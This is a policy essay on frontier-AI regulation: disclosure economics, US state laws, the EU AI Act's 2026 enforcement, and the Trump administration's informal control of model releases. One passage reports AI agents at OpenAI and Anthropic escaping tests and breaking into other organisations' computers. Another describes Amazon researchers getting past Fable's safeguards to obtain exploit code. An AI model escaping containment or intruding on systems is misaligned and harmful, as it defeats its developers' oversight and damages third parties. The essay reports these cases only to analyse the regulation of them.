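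Much besides the law changed between the 1920s and the 1950s, which weakens Stigler's comparison. The Depression hit shares issued in 1928 within two years, and measuring them against the market average removes only part of that effect. Average returns can also miss the law's benefit. As in Akerlof's used-car market, wary buyers offer less for every share, so they may earn a normal return on average while good companies struggle to raise money. Better information should make returns vary less, and Stigler did find less variation after the law, though he thought this was because the law had kept risky new companies out of the market. In 1989, the economist Carol Simon likewise found less variation. She also found that the law had improved investors' returns on new companies' shares sold outside the New York Stock Exchange, where buyers had known least.

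Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found a better experiment. Companies listed on stock exchanges had been required to publish regular accounts since 1934, but companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers, had not. In 1964 Congress extended the requirement to the larger over-the-counter companies. The economists could therefore compare the newly covered companies with similar listed companies that had followed the rules for years, over the same period.

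The 2006 paper found that shares of the companies that had to change the most rose between 11.5 and 22.1 per cent more than those of the comparison group between the law's proposal and its start. They also gained about 3.5 per cent in the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply. Investors evidently thought the rules were worth far more than the accounting bills. Some of the gain may have been a transfer from company insiders, who could no longer exploit what they knew, rather than new wealth. This is still much stronger evidence than Stigler's.

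Disclosure can also be too expensive for small firms. In 1999, regulators told companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, a quotation service for small stocks, to file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission or leave. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz found that about three-quarters of the companies that had not been filing left the Bulletin Board.

In the 1964 study, companies that had previously disclosed little gained the most. If AI laws work similarly, they will change secretive developers' behaviour more than that of companies like Anthropic, which had published its plans for years.

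### Why a safety plan is harder to price

Suppose a listed company reveals that it earned $2 a share when investors expected $3. If similar companies sell for 15 times their earnings, the share is worth about $30 rather than $45. The first investor to notice can profit by selling. Selling lowers the price, so even people who never read the accounts see the effect of the news.

If an AI developer discloses that it will add safeguards once a model gives novices "meaningful" help with biological weapons, a reader cannot tell whether this halves the chance of an attack or makes no difference. Accountants measure profits in dollars and can check a forecast within a year, but catastrophic risk has no common unit and there is very little experience of it. Illinois requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes the summaries easier to collect but does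 not make different companies' risk ratings comparable.

Even readers who fully understood the plan might have little reason to act on it. A customer who switches to a safer developer pays any extra cost but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, because most victims of an attack would be strangers. Shareholders care about damages the company might have to pay, but they can lose no more than their investment. Disclosure is a good remedy for information asymmetry, but catastrophic risk is mostly an externality, which disclosure handles badly.

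The plans are still useful to people who do not trade on them. Independent researchers can point out a missing test, insurers and large business customers can ask difficult questions before signing a contract, and legislators can learn which safeguards are practical before they require any. None of them is rewarded for careful reading as quickly as an investor is, so the benefits will probably come more slowly than they did in 1964.

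### Equal rules and the revenue threshold

The revenue threshold protects new companies from the problem that Bushee and Leuz found. The hypothetical $3 million audit would cost a developer just above the threshold only 0.6 per cent of its revenue. Engine, which represents start-ups, objects that rules for the largest models still affect the companies that build on them. The rules do affect those companies if a developer raises its prices or delays a release, but a large developer's customers are unlikely to notice the cost of a safety plan and an audit when it is spread across all of them.

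This exemption conflicts with Hayek's demand that limits on production "affect all potential producers equally". Two companies could train equally dangerous models with the same number of chips, and only the one with more revenue would need a safety plan. Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, but it is only a very rough measure of the harm the company could do. By 2025 Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion without selling a product. Such a company could train a frontier model and escape most of the duties. The California Legislature anticipated part of this problem, noting in SB 53 that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law.

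A rule that depends on size can still be general. In 1960 Hayek accepted that laws must often treat classes of people differently, and he thought a distinction was fair if people both inside and outside the class could see it as justified. The three state laws name no company. Any developer that passes both thresholds takes on the same duties, and a growing company can anticipate them because the revenue test uses the previous year's figures. Anthropic and OpenAI, both inside the class, each endorsed one of the laws. Congress also set a size threshold in 1964, when it exempted over-the-counter companies with few assets or few shareholders, and hardly anyone regards that as favouritism towards small firms.

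The exemption for smaller AI developers departs from Hayek's rule to protect the open entry he also wanted. It is justified for paperwork, but less so for incident reporting, which requires almost nothing of a developer until something goes wrong. The states were right to impose that duty on smaller frontier developers, though they should have backed it with a penalty.

Companies are unlikely to stay just below the threshold, because they would have to give up millions in sales to avoid writing a safety plan. Other thresholds can lead companies to do this, as France's experience with firm-size rules suggests.

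The computing threshold may also cover the wrong models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a definition can burden relatively harmless models if it is too broad and miss dangerous ones if it is too narrow. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by January 2027. The department must consider whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would cover it, and whether outsiders could check this. Hayek would have approved of both criteria. But only the legislature can change the definitions, so the law may lag behind the technology. Letting officials change them would be quicker but less predictable.

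### Regulating companies rather than models

Some critics think it is a mistake to base the law on models at all. Bronwyn Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models, and that developers cannot do it alone. A hospital knows more than OpenAI about how a wrong answer could hurt a patient. But a hospital regulator can do nothing about stolen model weights or a model that misbehaves inside the developer's company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also warns that rules on use can be just as onerous as rules on models, partly because they apply to the many businesses that use AI rather than the few that develop it.

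The same Carnegie paper, by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating frontier AI companies as whole organisations. A law might cover every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, whatever the size of its models. They argue that the computing power used to train a model is becoming a worse guide to its danger, because developers can improve the model cheaply after its main training run or run it for longer on each answer. Many risks come from how a company behaves rather than from one model. Weak security at a company exposes all its models, and a company may use an unreleased model to write code or do research for months. Bank regulators similarly examine a bank's reserves and management instead of approving each loan.

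This argument is persuasive for large developers, and the state laws already reflect much of it. The revenue test applies to the company, and the safety plan must cover security, internal use and governance. But the laws still cover a company only if it has a single model above 10²⁶ operations. A developer that combined several smaller models into an equally capable system might not be covered.

A spending threshold has gaps too, because a small team could copy much of a leading model's ability at a fraction of the original cost by training on that model's answers. Aviation regulators use both approaches, certifying the aircraft and separately checking the airline. AI laws could likewise cover any company above a spending threshold and any model that showed a specific dangerous ability in testing, although the second would need better tests than researchers have now.

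### Prices, entry, generality and cost

None of the three laws regulates the price of AI or limits how many models a company may release. They do little to keep new companies out, since a company can grow to $500 million in revenue before most of the duties begin, and no company needs an official's approval to sell a model. The duties are published in advance, and officials must go to court to fine a company for breaking its safety plan. The main source of uncertainty is New York's power to add reporting requirements, but the office must do so by regulation and can only require more information.

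By Hayek's test, these are among the mildest rules a government could write for a dangerous industry. They leave the AI market about as free as securities law leaves the stock market. A strict libertarian would still object that the state is forcing companies to speak.

The three states' laws are probably worth having, mainly because they place so little burden on developers. The large developers had already written most of the documents, and they have continued to release new models every few months during a year under California's SB 53. The benefits are likely to be modest too. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that could face it, and a developer willing to take serious risks can describe them in careful language and proceed. The states could make the laws more useful, with almost no added burden, by requiring developers to report stolen model weights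 before anyone is hurt.

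## The European Union: common rules as the basis of a single market

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, covers much the same developers as the American state laws but gives officials far stronger powers. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) opens by naming a better "functioning of the internal market" among its purposes. The EU presents its rules as a condition for having a free market, while opponents of AI rules in the United States say such rules would damage one.

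### Why the EU calls the Act a market measure

The EU may legislate only where its treaties authorise it to, and they give it no general power over AI or public safety. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national laws to create an internal market, in which goods, services, people and capital move freely among 27 countries. In 2000 the Court of Justice struck down an EU ban on tobacco advertising because an earlier version of this article did not amount to a general power to regulate markets. A law based on the article has to remove real obstacles to trade or real distortions of competition. The EU therefore had a strong legal reason to present the AI Act as a market measure, even if it also had other aims.

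The market argument does have substance, though. Without a single EU law, a developer selling throughout the EU might have to follow up to 27 sets of rules, and any country could keep out a product that its neighbours allowed. The Act stops member states from adding their own restrictions on AI unless it explicitly permits them, as it does for laws that protect workers. In American terms, the Act combines preemption with rules of its own, as the FRONTIER Act does, but its rules cover far more than catastrophic risk.

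Nobody knows how many of the 27 countries would have passed their own AI laws, so the saving is hard to estimate. Some differences between countries also remain. Italy passed its own AI law in September 2025, which made spreading harmful deepfakes a crime.

The EU has another way to open markets, which Hayek would probably have preferred. In 1979 the Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing less alcohol than German law required. A product that is legal in one member state can normally be sold in the others, so member states can compete by setting different rules. But governments may block imports to protect health or safety, so this method is least useful for products they consider dangerous.

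The treaties also commit the EU to "a highly competitive social market economy". The economist Alfred Müller-Armack popularised the term "social market economy" in West Germany in the late 1940s, combining ordoliberal ideas about competition with a larger role for social policy. The phrase means that EU law does not treat laissez-faire as the normal state of a market, but it is too broad to determine whether a particular AI rule is lawful. Marusvić's *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* describes the AI Act as part of a shift towards a "common regulated market".

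The Court has still set limits on official discretion. In 2016 it considered a Greek law that the labour minister had used to block mass redundancies at a cement company. The Court cited the social market economy and accepted that a government might require approval for mass redundancies, but it rejected the Greek law because the criteria were so vague that employers could not tell when the minister would refuse. Hayek would have disliked the Court's acceptance of approval requirements but agreed with its objection to vague criteria.

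### What model developers must do

Under *Article 53* of the Act, a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must keep technical documentation for regulators, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

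The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the model's abilities and number of users.

Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the models from theft. These duties apply regardless of revenue, so a start-up like Safe Superintelligence would take on all of them as soon as it released such a model in the EU.

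The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must justify its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers, and normally must bring in outside evaluators. Developers have five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, even if no one is hurt. The lack of such a requirement is the largest gap in the American state laws.

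Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of requirements that went well beyond the Act. It must still comply with the Act and show the Commission by other means that it does.

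The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the limit is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. For a start-up with almost no revenue, the limit is still €15 million. The Commission can also demand information, test a model, require safeguards, and make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

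### What is in force in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. It did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model developers.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 |
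| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2025, but August 2027 for models already on sale |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

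The omnibus also gave mid-sized companies some of the relief that small companies already had. It made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

The delay spared companies from having to follow rules without the standards that explain them. But the EU published the delay only nine days before the old deadline of August 2, 2026. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than necessary, while those that had gambled on a delay benefited. A general rule is less useful for planning if companies doubt that its start date will hold.

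Enforcement began quickly. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. During the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and demanded more. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations, although it said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

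The law may not support the Commission. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental escape. The Commission's best argument is that developers must assess risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale. That argument is stronger for a model already on the market than for an unreleased one.

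The gap follows from the Act's legal basis. A law about placing products on the market is poorly suited to dangers that arise before there is a product to sell. The American state laws don't have that purpose, and they explicitly cover the risks of a developer's internal use of its models.

The Commission also depends heavily on what developers tell it, as the FAA did with Boeing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from safety groups and researchers who want the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

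### Two studies of what European rules cost

The best-known evidence that EU technology rules reduce innovation concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half.

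The economists argue that the loss to consumers can be large even though many of the lost apps had few users, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. If one new app in a thousand becomes a hit, halving the number of new apps also removes about half the hits. Using a model of demand and entry, they estimated that the GDPR would reduce consumers' gains from apps by about a third in the long run. This is a rare attempt to estimate the value of Hayek's uncounted inventions.

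The estimate lacks a comparison group of similar apps unaffected by the GDPR, because the law applies to any app that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever its developer is based. The study therefore relies heavily on timing, and Google was tightening its own Play Store rules in the same period. The estimate also leaves out the value of the privacy that users gained. Still, such a sharp fall in new apps just as the law took effect is hard to dismiss.

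In a 2023 paper, Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied a different kind of rule. French companies take on many extra duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council, so a company with 49 employees has a reason not to develop a product that would make it grow. Using tax and patent records, the economists found that the share of French firms with new patents dropped sharply just below the threshold.

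Firms close to the threshold might have been less inventive for some other reason, so the economists also examined how firms responded when foreign demand for their products rose. Most patented more, but the increase was much smaller among those just below 50 employees. The economists calculated that the rules worked like a tax of about 2.5 per cent on profits and reduced innovation in France by 5.4 per cent. The loss was confined to minor improvements, because a company with an idea that could take it from 45 employees to 500 has little reason to care about a rule that starts at 50.

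Neither result carries over directly to frontier AI developers. Many apps earn almost nothing, so a legal bill of a few thousand euros can make their owners give up. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and a company that can raise that much will not abandon the project to avoid writing a risk assessment. The French finding on radical inventions also suggests that a modest fixed burden would not deter a company with a serious chance of building a leading model.

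The studies are more worrying for small companies that build products on other developers' models. These companies have to follow the GDPR, and some will come under the high-risk rules from December 2027. Like the French firms, a developer well behind the leaders might stay just under the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but a company trying to build the world's best model would have to exceed it.

### Moving abroad and withholding products

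A company that dislikes a country's rules can comply, leave, or move the regulated activity elsewhere and keep selling to the same customers. The last option is called regulatory arbitrage. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" exception to copyright, and then offered the search service in Europe too. European copyright law did not apply to copies made in the United States.

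The AI Act leaves much less room for regulatory arbitrage. It applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and requires the developer to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law even if it trains the model abroad. Lancieri and colleagues find that arbitrage is fairly rare even among digital companies, partly because firms expect governments to extend their laws in response.

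Arbitrage can also happen inside the EU. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and its data protection authority became the main enforcer of the GDPR for many of them. Other national authorities could still act on their own, and in March 2023 Italy's ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools to bypass the block increased. The GDPR set common rules but left enforcement to national authorities. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models by letting only the Commission enforce the rules.

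Companies more often respond to EU law by withholding a product. In 2024 Meta kept a model that could process images out of the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Stan (2026) reports in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple did the same with its new Siri for iPhones and iPads in June 2026. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology platforms. European customers go without these products whether or not the companies' complaints are fair.

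The AI Act may not explain all of these cases. Constantin (2026), in *Google adds three features to its AI plans*, notes that Google blocked its agent Gemini Spark in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom without giving a reason. The Act does not apply in Switzerland or the United Kingdom, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The leading American developers still sell their main models in Europe, but the Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, and a large fine could lead them to reconsider.

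### Why Europe has few leading AI developers

Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 counted 40 notable AI models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. Critics of EU regulation often cite gaps like this, but the AI Act's duties for model developers began only in August 2025, and Europe already lacked a rival to Google or Amazon long before the GDPR. The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet no independent British company has joined the leading developers since Google bought DeepMind, the country's best-known AI company, in 2014.

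A better version of the argument is that European start-ups face European rules earlier than American ones do, even though the rules are the same for every developer selling in Europe. An American start-up can grow at home first and deal with European law once it can afford the lawyers, while a European start-up that begins with local customers has to comply from the first day. This is probably a real disadvantage, but it comes much more from the GDPR and employment law than from the rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

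A shortage of capital is a stronger explanation. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reported to the Commission in 2024 that the EU accounted for 5 per cent of the venture capital raised worldwide, compared with 52 per cent for the United States. Nearly 30 per cent of the European start-ups that reached a value of over $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. In 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, a record round for a European AI company. OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion the same year, about twenty times as much, and a developer with so much less money than its rival cannot buy enough chips to compete at the frontier.

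Draghi also found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. This has a limited effect on the cost of training. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that energy made up only 2 to 6 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model, so tripling the price would add at most 12 per cent. Energy is a bigger obstacle to running models for millions of customers, and slow connections to the electricity grid can delay a data centre by years.

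Market fragmentation makes the shortage of capital worse. A start-up that expands from France to Germany faces another language, tax system and insolvency law, which slows its growth and makes it less attractive to investors. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between European countries were equivalent to a tariff of about 110 per cent on services. It inferred this from how little the countries trade with one another, so the figure includes the effects of differences in language and taste that no law can remove. But many of the barriers are legal, and a single European rulebook can lower them. The shortage of capital and market fragmentation probably explain most of Europe's weakness in AI, with regulation making it somewhat worse.

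### The four questions applied to the AI Act

The Act does not set the price of AI or limit how many models a company may sell, and developers need no permission to release a general-purpose model. The high-risk rules will be more restrictive. Companies will have to show that a product meets the requirements before they sell it, although in most cases they will be able to assess it themselves.

The Act gives the same duties to all developers of equally powerful models. This brings it closer than the American state laws to Hayek's demand that rules affect all producers equally, but it does less than they do to protect small newcomers. Its standards are also vague. A developer must follow the "state of the art" and keep risks acceptable, and even signing the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. A Commission spokesman said in September that officials could recall models "in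 extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Developers can challenge such an order in court, but they cannot yet reliably predict what would lead to one.

The duties for the most powerful models are probably worth their cost. Most leading developers had already accepted similar duties voluntarily, and EU officials can check a company's claims by inspecting its models, a power the American states lack. The high-risk rules are harder to defend in their present form, since they will affect many small firms and the EU was not ready to apply them on time. The studies of apps and French firms give the EU good reason to use the delay to make those rules cheaper to follow.

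## The American government's informal control of model releases in 2026

The Trump administration opposes laws like the EU's AI Act and has tried since 2025 to stop American states from regulating AI. Yet in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to take its two most capable models off the market for almost three weeks, and it persuaded OpenAI to hold back its next model. Congress had passed no law on the release of AI models, and officials published no criteria for their decisions. A government that rejects regulation can still severely restrict a market by giving discretionary orders to individual companies.

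### From the Pentagon's blacklist to the June order

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, designated the company a "supply chain risk". By law, that label is for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy on military systems. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the designation legally dubious. Anthropic challenged it in court. The case was still going on in the summer, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

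Like any customer, the Pentagon was free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else. Blacklisting the company as a danger to national security went much further, because it can also deter other firms that sell to the military from doing business with Anthropic.

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company thought the model was too dangerous for general release, so it gave access to the government and a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

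The White House then began work on an executive order about such models. According to The Next Web, officials replaced an early plan for mandatory 90-day reviews with voluntary 30-day reviews. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order in May, but called off the signing after a few last-minute phone calls.

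On June 2, Trump signed a version of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and gave the head of the National Security Agency, an electronic intelligence agency, the final say on which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The order places this period before the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait considerably longer than 30 days. Most summaries instead describe it as 30 days before public release.

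The same section of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* said the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". According to the law firm King & Spalding, the administration also denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models and called that level of control "government overreach".

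### How an export control stopped sales at home

On June 9 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its security partners and Fable 5 to the public. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. A person close to the company told the Reuters reporter Freifeld that Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before the release and had received its approval.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

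Export controls normally stop companies from sending goods or technology abroad. But American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". If a company lets an Indian engineer in Texas read controlled chip designs, that counts as an export to India.

Lutnick's ban covered people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, including American customers.

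Lutnick could act overnight because he used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department doesn't have to announce such a letter or invite comments. It had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but using export controls on AI models was unprecedented, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

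The legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, never its weights or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that export rules don't cover, and in 2016 it stated that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The government's best reply is that a foreign company could ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. But engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from finished software too, and the rules don't treat giving that software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

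Rozenshtein thinks the government had a plausible argument, since an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. He is less sure that the argument could justify blocking every answer to every foreigner. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

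The rule Lutnick cited is also about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but his ban applied to Canadians too. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on June 23.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models on sale had the same abilities, what would persuade him to lift the restriction, and who would decide. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

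### The security reasons

Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards could use the same abilities. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past some of those safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

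David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He presented the export controls as a last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety. In the letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries would use the models.

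Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, described the bypass as narrow and the flaws as minor and already known. The company later reported that every model it tested could write the same attack code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter, and the government never published any evidence against it. Anthropic also said that government testers had found Fable's safeguards extremely strong. On the public evidence, the bypass gave attackers very little they could not already get elsewhere.

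Officials did not know all of this on June 12. A bypass that looks narrow may be the first sign of a much wider one, and it takes days to find out. If hackers used those days to attack hospitals or banks, no later order could undo the damage. This is a good reason to suspend a model first and investigate afterwards, but a weaker reason to keep the restriction for 18 days. It also does not explain why the government left other models with the same ability on sale.

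The controls led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests, so ordinary customers got a slightly worse product.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26 Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos 5 but kept Fable 5 off the market, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him attributing the decision to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models.

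Also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, although it had planned an open launch. The company said it did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy. The administration cleared the model for broad release on July 8.

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats the GPT-5.6 case as answering whether the government was singling out Anthropic. The case only partly answers this, because OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received a legal order. But an official told Axios that the administration had also asked Anthropic to pause its release, without success, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. When OpenAI received its request, it had just seen what could happen to a company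 that refused.

The administration met its August 1 deadline for finishing the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered. It presented the document to selected companies on August 4 but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Leaked details show that the framework covers closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if the models have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. But it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

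Leaving out open models makes some sense while they trail closed ones by several months. But it also means the government has no agreed process for reviewing the models that nobody can withdraw after release.

On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for disclosure of the framework, the names of participating companies and the framework's legal basis. Allen (2026) argues on the group's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials were choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor.

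The government refused on October 30 to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of these records, which includes the seven-page framework itself. Officials withheld the framework partly because they said disclosure could gravely damage national security. That claim is odd, since they had already shown the document to a room full of companies. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that Trump's order made the test of hacking abilities classified, but not the framework.

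The list also includes 28 messages to AI companies, sent between June 25 and September 17, naming the trusted partners whom officials had cleared to use a model before its release. The government says it is protecting confidential customer lists that the companies submitted. This suggests the developers proposed customers and officials decided which of them could use the model early. The framework was still secret in early November.

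### Criticism from the right and left

Londoño (2026) makes a libertarian argument in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the Cato Institute. He dislikes the FDA's approval of medicines and does not want a similar agency for AI, but he notes that the FDA follows an established process, ties its decisions to specific risks and answers to Congress. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private with officials who had given it only verbal evidence, and the public learned about Amazon's claims from the press.

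The comparison with the FDA is fair about procedure but not about speed. The FDA takes about ten months to review a standard drug application, after years of trials. The Trump administration cleared GPT-5.6 in 12 days and Fable 5 in 18. Given a choice between the two systems, many developers would probably accept the uncertainty to avoid the delay.

Londoño also argues that companies that do not submit to the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case may be more worrying, because Anthropic did submit its model and this did not protect it.

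Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI in the Trump administration, had predicted that the June order would lead to compulsory approval in practice. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complains that nobody knows what a company must do to get a model approved. He thinks even the administration did not know which safety practices would satisfy it. If Ball is right, officials could not have solved the problem by publishing their criteria in June, because they had none. Bailey (2026) makes a similar criticism in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, and calls the government's approach "vibe policymaking".

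The left-leaning Center for American Progress worries more about favouritism. Its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that officials could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or delay one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, and the Center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

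Some evidence suggests hostility towards Anthropic. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls and boasted that the Pentagon had already kicked the company out "forever". But Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks, which does not look like a determined effort to ruin the company. Outsiders cannot tell whether a decision reflects security concerns or a grudge when officials publish neither their criteria nor their evidence.

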